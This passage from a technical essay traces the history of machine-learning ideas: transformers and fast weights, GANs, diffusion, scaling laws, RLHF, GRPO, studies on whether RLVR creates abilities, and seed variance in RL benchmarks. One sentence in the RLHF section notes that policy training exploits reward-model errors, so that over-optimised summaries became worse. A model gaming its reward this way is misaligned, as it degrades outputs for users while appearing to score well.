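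Vaswani and colleagues added several attention "heads" per layer, which run in parallel with separate queries, keys and values. They also added signals that mark each word's position, because attention ignores word order. Most of the other parts were recent. Residual connections dated from 2015 and layer normalization from 2016, and other researchers had already applied attention within a single text. The transformer's central discovery was that attention, which began as an aid to recurrent networks, could replace recurrence entirely.

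Transformers need more memory and computation than recurrent networks to process long texts. Irie and Gershman explain that a recurrent network's memory stays the same size, while a transformer stores a key and a value for every word and compares each new word with all earlier ones. A text of 1,000 words takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 words takes about 50 million.

Attention is a general idea, since a network can use it to look up any information it has stored. Developers have recently applied it to layers as well as words. A residual network adds up the outputs of all its layers with equal weight, so each layer's share of the total shrinks as the network gets deeper. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a remedy from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi language models. Its "attention residuals"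 give each layer a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, with weights from a softmax. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes a variant that looks up the change each layer made. The gains so far are small but consistent, for about 4% more training cost, according to the developer's figures relayed in Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that another developer has adopted the method.

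### What fast-weight networks anticipated

Schmidhuber traces the transformer back to networks that he published in 1991. In these, a "slow" network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of a "fast" network while the pair reads a sequence. At each step the slow network produces a key k and a value v, and adds their product to the fast weights W. A query q then retrieves an output y:

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
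y_t = W_t q_t

If the network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under the key (0, 1), the fast weights become (5, 7). The query (1, 0) then retrieves 5. Other researchers had worked with fast-changing weights in the 1980s, but their networks did not learn how to change them.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that attention without the softmax is the same calculation. The proof rests on the fact that one can multiply matrices in either grouping:

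V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q

The left side is attention, which compares the query with each key and then adds up the values, weighted by their keys' scores. In the example, the query (1, 0) scores 1 against the first key and 0 against the second, so the output is 1 · 5 + 0 · 7 = 5. The right side first combines the keys and values into one matrix, the fast weights. Apart from a step that normalizes the result, the same holds for "linear" attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler function.

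Schmidhuber was an interested party, but the algebra is easy to check, and Schlag and colleagues credit others with parts of it. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) also notes that Jimmy Ba and colleagues showed the link between fast weights and unnormalized attention in 2016.

The proof does not cover the softmax, which makes a large practical difference. With keys of length d, fast weights can hold at most d pairs without mixing them up, because no more than d keys can be at right angles to each other. In the example, a third key such as (0.6, 0.8) would overlap with both others. The softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so it can pick one item out of a very large memory. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, even a memory that grows forever is no more powerful than fast weights of fixed size. The linear transformers of 2020 performed much worse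 than ordinary ones. The 1991 networks also had no separate query, and they were not deep stacks of identical layers that a computer could train in parallel.

Schmidhuber therefore has a strong claim to linear attention and a weaker one to the transformer. Even if both claims hold, the idea dates from 1991, so it doesn't support the view that the main ideas were known by 1990.

Schlag and colleagues also found a way to make fast weights more useful. Plain addition cannot correct a stored value. If the network has stored 5 under the key (1, 0) and now stores 8 under the same key, the query returns 13. Their version first retrieves the old value and then adds only a fraction β of the difference:

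W_t = W_{t−1} + β(v_t − W_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀ

With β = 1 the query returns 8, and with β = 0.5 it returns 6.5. This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff used in 1960 to train a single unit. Here the network uses it to update its own memory while reading. For several years, networks that used the rule this way were slow to train because each step depended on the one before, but in 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues worked out how to process the steps in parallel.

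Large models now use this method. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) claimed that a mixture of delta-rule layers and ordinary attention had for the first time beaten ordinary attention alone in fair comparisons. Their model had 48 billion parameters, or learned numbers. In July 2026 Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. By Raschka's count, 69 of its 93 layers use the delta rule, and the November 2026 version keeps all 69. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) describes such mixtures as increasingly common among leading models with public weights, often with three linear-attention layers for each ordinary attention layer.

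The Qwen team at Alibaba published a more informative comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). They trained three versions of a 28-layer model on 480 billion tokens and averaged each version's scores on nine benchmarks. One version used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer. For the remaining layers, one of these used delta-rule layers and the other used attention restricted to the 128 nearest tokens.

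| Other three layers in every four | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full attention | 49.87 |
| Attention to nearby tokens | 51.15 |
| Delta rule | 53.81 |

Delta-rule layers did best, but even the crude restriction to nearby tokens beat full attention, so part of the advantage seems to come from mixing layer types rather than from fast weights. The Qwen team warns that the test does not isolate the cause of each improvement. They kept some full attention because a fixed-size memory has trouble reproducing exact details from far back. *HydraHead* (2026) gives the same reason for combining the two layer types. Fast weights proved useful after more than thirty years, but these designs still rely on softmax attention to recall such details.

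The mixtures also test one of the transformer's additions, position signals. The delta-rule layers process text in order, so they carry information about position themselves. Kimi K3 has no position signals. The Qwen team found that removing them from the full-attention layers made little difference at first, but after later training the model more often failed to stop writing.

### Generative adversarial networks

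Two ideas about generating data have a stronger claim to be new concepts than the transformer does, because they introduced new kinds of training objective. The transformer is a powerful way to represent text, but it does not change what a network learns from.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a fake image. A detector D outputs the probability that an image x is real. Training changes the detector to raise the following quantity, and the generator to lower it:

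E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. If a kind of picture is three times as common among the real images as among the fakes, the best detector gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. When the generator matches the real images perfectly, the best detector gives every image a probability of 0.5. Backpropagation carries derivatives back through the detector to the image, which shows how to change each pixel to make the image look more real, and then into the generator.

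An older approach compares the generated image with a real one pixel by pixel. This works badly when many different images are acceptable, because a model can keep its error low by producing a blurred average of them. A GAN learns its own standard of comparison by training a detector, and blurring is one of the first faults the detector learns to spot.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, also claims that the idea behind GANs was already in his 1990 system. In that system, one network produced outputs and another predicted their effects. The first was trained to maximise the prediction error that the second was trained to minimise, which pushed it towards outputs whose effects the second had not yet learned to predict. A GAN is the case in which the effect is 1 if the output belongs to a given set, such as real images,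 and 0 otherwise.

The mathematical relationship is real, but the shared description, two networks with opposing objectives, is too broad, since it also covers two networks that learn checkers by playing each other. It omits the purpose of GANs, which was to train one network to imitate a dataset by using another network's assessments of its output. Olli Niemitalo described something closer to a GAN in a 2010 blog post but did not build it, so the specific idea appears to date from around 2010.

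Getting GANs to work took longer. Early in training the detector easily identifies the fakes, which leaves the generator with little gradient to learn from. If the detector gives a fake a probability of 0.01 of being real, the gradient of the objective's second term, measured at the detector's final unit before the logistic function, has a size of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a gradient of 0.99 at the same point. Training remained unstable, and the generator often produced the same few convincing images repeatedly. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues found design rules, including convolution and batch normalization, that made GANs much more reliable. By late 2017 researchers at Nvidia could generate convincing faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

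### Diffusion models

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the first diffusion model in 2015. They took the idea from physics, where diffusion spreads a drop of ink through water until its shape is lost. Adding a little random noise to an image many times similarly turns it into pure noise. Each small step is nearly reversible, so a network can learn to undo it. A network that has learned to undo all the steps can start from pure noise and produce a new image.

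In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training. They take an image x₀, pick a noise level at random and mix in noise ε:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from nearly 1 for a slightly noisy image to nearly 0 for one that is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual noise ε. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.5, a is 0.36 and the noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.6 · 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5. If the network predicts −0.9, the loss is 0.01, and the prediction implies an original brightness of 0.37. Because these estimates are imperfect, the finished model removes only a little of the predicted noise at a time, over 1,000 steps.

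Each training example therefore has a known right answer, and no competing network can destabilize the training. The model doesn't have to produce a whole image from nothing in one step, because the task is divided into a long series of easy problems.

Several parts of diffusion models had precedents. In 2008, Pascal Vincent and colleagues trained networks to remove noise from their inputs as a form of pre-training. Vincent showed in 2011 that a network trained this way learns which small changes would make its input more like the data. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used this result with many levels of noise to generate images in 2019, and Ho and colleagues showed that their diffusion method was closely related. But nobody before 2015 seems to have proposed generating data by learning to reverse a gradual process of corruption. The idea also works for sound, video and the shapes of proteins.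 It is probably the clearest example in this period of an advance that relied on a concept unavailable in 1990.

The diffusion models of 2015 produced much poorer images than GANs soon did, and few researchers worked on them. By 2020, diffusion models competed with GANs on small images, and by 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI had built diffusion models that beat the best GANs on ImageNet.

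### Why good ideas had to wait

| Idea | First stated | Practical success | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation in deep networks | by 1986 | 2010–2012 | Faster processors, labelled data, better units |
| Fast weights | 1991 | 2025–2026 | Parallel training, combination with softmax attention |
| GANs | 2010–2014 | 2015–2017 | Convolutional designs, normalization |
| Diffusion | 2015 | 2020 | Simpler loss, better networks |

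Diffusion models needed more than faster hardware. If hardware had been the only obstacle, Christiano's students could have picked good ideas out of the literature and run them on faster machines, which is roughly how the 2010 handwriting record was set. Ho and colleagues trained their small-image diffusion model in under 11 hours on a single board of Google's specialised processors, and a well-equipped laboratory could probably have afforded that much computation in 2015. But the laboratory would have lacked the simpler loss and a good enough network. Ho and colleagues' network used residual connections from image recognition and self-attention from translation.

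Missing implementation details can therefore delay a new concept, and those details may come from researchers working on something else. This makes it hard to judge a published idea that does not yet work. Between 2015 and 2019, it was reasonable to prefer GANs to diffusion models because GANs produced better images. A researcher who chose the transformer over fast weights in 2017 would have been right for most of the next decade.

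Diffusion and fast weights are well known because they eventually succeeded, and nobody has counted the ideas from the same years that researchers retried on faster machines and abandoned again. These two successes therefore do not show that ideas that failed at first usually work later.

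## Language models, human feedback and learned reasoning

The language models behind today's chatbots first learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then to give answers that people prefer. Since about 2024, they have also learned to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the ideas behind these stages are much older than others.

### Predicting the next word

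In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitation English by picking each word at random according to how often it followed the one before. The results read naturally for a few words at a time. Three years later he had people guess the next letter of a text and used their mistakes to estimate how unpredictable English is. When people could see the previous 100 letters, he estimated the unpredictability at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

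Language models still learn by minimizing a measure from Shannon's theory. If a model gives probability p to the word that comes next, its loss is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

Counting which words follow which fails for longer contexts, because most long sequences never occur in any collection of text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different sequences of ten words. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave each word a list of learned numbers, from which a neural network predicted the next word. Words with similar uses ended up with similar lists, so what the network learned from a sentence about a cat in a bedroom also helped it with one about a dog in a kitchen. On a collection of about a million words, the network reached a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best counting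 method. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose between. The family-tree network of 1986 had already learned such lists for a couple of dozen people, and Bengio's group showed that the idea worked on ordinary text.

OpenAI kept the same training objective for GPT-2 (2019) but used a larger model and more data. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. It could do some tasks it hadn't been trained for, such as writing a rough summary when a user typed "TL;DR:" after an article.

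GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, also did better at a task when the prompt contained examples of it, without any change to its weights. It got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with a few dozen. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit additions right.

This in-context learning was an empirical discovery, because OpenAI had not built a mechanism for it. The concept was older, since Hochreiter and two colleagues had deliberately trained LSTM networks in 2001 to learn new functions while their weights stayed fixed. Researchers were surprised in 2020 that plain next-word prediction produced the same ability, and that the ability grew with the size of the model.

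It is less clear how much the models learn from the examples. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones, and accuracy on classification tasks hardly fell. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model which task and format the user wanted. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models did follow labels that had been deliberately reversed, so those models were learning something new from the prompt.

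### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and computing power increase. A group at Baidu had found similar regularities in 2017. Two years after Kaplan's paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to over 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which Shannon had estimated for letters. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34, so doubling the parameters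 reduces A/N^α by about 21%.

They also estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives penalties of 0.052 for size and 0.251 for data. Chinchilla, which the team built to test the formula, had a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the data. Its penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, a lower total than Gopher's. It beat Gopher on most tests. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done no better than Chinchilla. Kaplan's group had advised putting most extra computing power into larger models, but Hoffmann's group found that size and data should grow together.

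A fitted regularity can be a conceptual advance only if it contains an idea that still holds when the fitted numbers change. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, refitted this formula to data they had recovered from the paper's charts and got different values, 1.82 for E and 0.37 for β. The form of the equation survived, but it has no generally accepted explanation. Similarly, in 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits, and physicists used it for 28 years before Niels Bohr supplied the new concept, a model of the atom that explained the formula.

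Scaling laws are therefore an empirical discovery. They gave companies a reason to spend far more on a training run than anyone had before, because companies could now estimate the resulting loss in advance. The laws don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, such as whether it can add three-digit numbers.

### Learning from human feedback

A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. People find it hard to write a formula for a good answer, but they can usually tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgments into a reward.

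A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score r. Training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person did choose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and backpropagation adjusts the reward model to lower it. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen.

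The language model then writes answers, and a policy gradient method makes high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity it maximises also contains a penalty for moving away from the original model:

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start. If β is 0.1, an answer with a score of 1.5 that has become 20 times as likely as under π₀ has a net reward of 1.2. An answer with a score of 2 that has become a million times as likely has a net reward of only 0.62. The penalty matters because reward models make mistakes, and training favours answers that they wrongly score highly. When OpenAI researchers optimised summaries too hard against a reward model in 2020, readers liked the summaries less.

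Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 and applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips a second or two long. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and others at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 they used it to train models that wrote better summaries. InstructGPT followed in 2022, with comparisons from about 40 contractors. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

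Most of the parts were much older. The formula for comparisons dates from 1952, and Tesauro's Neurogammon learned in the late 1980s to rate an expert's chosen backgammon move above the alternatives. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an expert rank a robot's behaviours, learned a score from the rankings and used it to search for better policies. Learning a goal from comparisons and then training an agent to pursue it was a new and general idea around 2011, so it counts as a conceptual advance from that time. The 2017 paper made it work with deep networks and few comparisons. InstructGPT added the discovery that a small amount of feedback changes a language model's behaviour on nearly every kind of request.

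Christiano published this paper at about the time he remarked that there had been no nontrivial theoretical insights since the 1980s. The paper and the remark were consistent by his own test, under which an idea is trivial if good students would soon find it.

### Chain of thought

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, which is often too little to solve a problem in a single step. It can do more computation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then only has to add them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked solutions of this kind into the prompt of a model with 540 billion parameters. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%, but small models did not benefit from the method.

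In 2017, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to write out the steps for solving algebra problems. Writing out steps to reach an answer is a general idea about how a machine can decide, and it was new in neural language models around then. The later discovery that a few examples in a prompt were enough to make a model write out steps was empirical.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several developments that led from these prompts to the training of reasoning models. One method samples many chains of thought and takes the most common answer. Another trains a verifier to pick the best of many solutions. A third, called STaR, has the model generate solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats. STaR is very close to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

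In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. On that year's AIME, a competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its R1-Zero model started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and its later training included no examples of reasoning. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the answer and the format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from about 16% to over 70%, its answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands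 of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers, and added a last stage to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

### How four answers become an update

R1's learning rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer's advantage compares its reward with the rest of the group:

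A_i = (r_i − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model samples four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 · 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Sensible steps in a wrong answer also become less likely, and only averaging over many questions corrects this. Like PPO, GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

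GRPO is very close to REINFORCE. Williams's 1992 rule already allowed for subtracting a baseline from the reward. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. PPO normally trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers, which saves the memory and computation that network would need. A close variant, leave-one-out REINFORCE, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

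| | Reward | Minus group average | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that GRPO without division by the standard deviation equals the leave-one-out version multiplied by a constant that depends on the group size.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much weight each question gets relative to the others, and it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. By the formula in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one correct answer in a group of eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages. When half the answers are correct, dividing only doubles them. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), earlier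 work had shown that, with large groups and no limit on the updates, GRPO acts like leave-one-out REINFORCE that maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the probability of a correct answer. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

These implementation details don't seem to matter very much. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE. For each, they measured how far the trained model's score with one attempt fell short of the base model's score with 256 attempts. On problems like those in training, the gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points.

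REINFORCE had been available for three decades, so something else must explain why reasoning models appeared only in 2024. If all the answers sampled for a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token solution about once in 10^47 tries. A model that has learned to predict text often gets a hard problem right once in every few dozen attempts, which is enough for REINFORCE to work. Pretraining thus supplied much of the exploration that reinforcement learning had lacked. Using an automatic check as the reward was not new either, since TD-Gammon had learned from wins and losses determined by the rules of backgammon.

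### Does RLVR create abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may never produce anything new if it can only reinforce answers that a model already produces. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

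Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

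Training can raise a model's average score while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average score is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers it on the other to zero, the average rises to 40% and pass@256 drops to 50%.

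Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the RLVR solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

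Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what the model knew beforehand. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and taught three versions of a small model to solve its problems, one working forwards, one backwards and one either way at random. Each method suited one of two problem types. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then brought the mixed version to at least 95%, mostly because it learned which method to use for each type. The versions that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither invented the method it lacked.

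The strongest argument that training gives models new abilities comes from problems with many steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70%, that probability rises to about 0.17. They trained models on single operations in four invented algebras and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight.

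Whether that is a new ability depends partly on how many attempts one allows. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, and a 99% chance within 2,000. By Yue's measure, with enough attempts, the model already had the ability. In practice, though, a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts is of very little use, and raising that rate to one in six makes a large difference to its users.

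Chaining similar operations may also be easier than combining different skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately became good at each but usually failed on problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that transfer works better in the other direction, since training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

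Differences in the difficulty of the training problems may explain many of these disagreements. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 within that range. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by as much as 42 points. Reinforcement learning could also carry the skills over to a second type of story setting if that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1% or less.

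A model can learn solution patterns it lacks from a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked ten problems per round that the model could solve only after more than 32 attempts, and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems and then ran ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models, while RLVR alone had lowered it by half a point. Despite the paper's title, the new solution patterns came from the teacher rather than from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised scores at every number of attempts.

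*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examined which choices RLVR changes. The experiment had a base model solve 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RLVR-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way raised the base model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%. Making it write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's rechecking, cut its score to 4.5%.

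These few tokens have large effects because everything the base model writes afterwards depends on them. The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although the lead over the base model could be due to chance. RLVR had therefore taught the model something useful about when to change course, even though the trained model alone solved no more problems within 256 attempts than the base model. Simply making the base model's likely answers even more likely recovered less than a third of the gain on easier problems and none consistently on AIME.

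On this evidence, RLVR mainly selects and strengthens abilities that a model gained in pretraining, but when the training problems are slightly too hard for the model, it also expands the range of problems the model can solve. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning but have not published comparable tests.

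### New data or new ideas

In a 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*, the researcher Jack Morris drew a more general conclusion from this history. He counts four breakthroughs: deep networks in 2012, transformers in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He says that the underlying mechanisms arguably all existed in the 1990s, and that each breakthrough came from a new source of data, first ImageNet, then the text of the web, then people's judgements, and finally verifiers such as calculators and compilers. He expects the next breakthrough to come from another source, perhaps video or robots.

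Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* had made a similar argument with dates. It covers six successes, from speech recognition in 1994 to DeepMind's Atari program in 2015. On average, the key algorithm was about 18 years old at the time of the success, and the key dataset was less than three. But the essay describes most of the programs as using a "variant" of the old algorithm, which obscures how much the algorithms had changed. The Atari variant, DQN, scored far lower without the parts it added to Q-learning. The essay also leaves out the age of the hardware, which was new in every case.

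The obvious objection to Morris is that data are useless until a method can exploit them, and three of his four sources had existed for a long time. Edge itself mentions that Google's translation software used 1.8 trillion tokens of text in 2005, six times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. But that software relied on counting short phrases, and it could not answer questions or learn a task from examples. Compilers are older than machine learning's main methods, and people could have compared pairs of answers at any time. These sources became valuable when researchers had the networks and computing power to learn from them.

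ImageNet fits Morris's account better, because the dataset was new but convolutional networks already existed. The method also mattered, though. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 competitions used older techniques and had error rates of 28% and 26%, while Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached about 16% in 2012 with the same kind of data.

Morris anticipates part of this objection, suggesting that without the transformer, researchers might have managed with LSTM networks or something else. He cites a project that spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it matched a transformer trained on the same data, and he takes this to suggest that every dataset limits what any method can learn from it. The scaling formula contains such a limit, since even an infinitely large model would have a loss of E + B/D^β. But B and β describe one family of models trained in one way, and a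 better method could lower B. The Qwen team's three architectures got different scores after training on the same amount of text, and Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTM networks matched transformers only near the beginning of a text.

Morris also dates human feedback to InstructGPT, which he says was the first proposal he knew of, but Christiano and colleagues had published the method five years earlier. The method changed little in that time, and people could have supplied comparisons at any point. The biggest improvement was in the language model. GPT-3 already contained much of what a helpful answer needed, so a few tens of thousands of comparisons could change how it behaved.

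His argument is strongest as a claim about how old the ideas are. Each new source needed a method for turning it into something a network could learn from: predicting the next word for plain text, a reward model for comparisons, and a pass or fail for verifiers. Of these methods, only training an agent on a reward learned from comparisons clearly dates from after 1990.

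## Experiments that separate an idea from its implementation

The evidence that a new method improves a system usually comes from the paper that introduces it and compares it with older methods. But the gains in such a comparison can come from careful tuning, better code or luck rather than from the idea. Since 2017, several groups have repeated these comparisons under fairer conditions, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared.

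### How an idea gets credit for tuning

A researcher might design a new network and try 20 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and layer size, until it works well. The researcher might then compare it with an older network that uses the settings from its original paper. The new network would probably win even if the two designs were equally good, because the researcher adjusted only one of them to the task.

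Luck can also make a new method look better than an old one. Training usually starts from random weights and takes examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 points above the average. Someone who compares the best run of a new method with an average run of an old one will therefore find a gain of about 1.9 points even if the methods are identical.

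In a fair comparison, both methods get the same data and the same number of parameters or amount of computation. Researchers tune each method separately and with equal effort, using data that are not in the final test. They then run each method with several random seeds and check whether the difference between the methods is larger than the variation between runs. To learn which part of a method causes a gain, they also need ablations, which test the method with parts removed. Preferably they test every combination, because parts can interact, as replay and the target network did in DQN.

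### Seeds and code in reinforcement learning

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested policy gradient methods on simulated robots. In one experiment, they trained the same algorithm ten times to make a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that the algorithms were different. Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so one split doesn't show how often this happens. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

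The results also depended on the code. Several groups had independently programmed the algorithm in that experiment, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). With the same main settings, the original code scored 1,939 on HalfCheetah, another version scored 834, and OpenAI's public version scored 205. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, OpenAI's version scored slightly higher than the original.

PPO, TRPO's better-known successor, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah in the same tests. That is more than ten times the score of OpenAI's TRPO, the version PPO's inventors had used in their comparison. But PPO's lead over the original TRPO code is smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores. PPO's score on Hopper also fell from 2,790 to 61 when Henderson and colleagues gave it a policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units instead of 64 and 64.

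### PPO and TRPO

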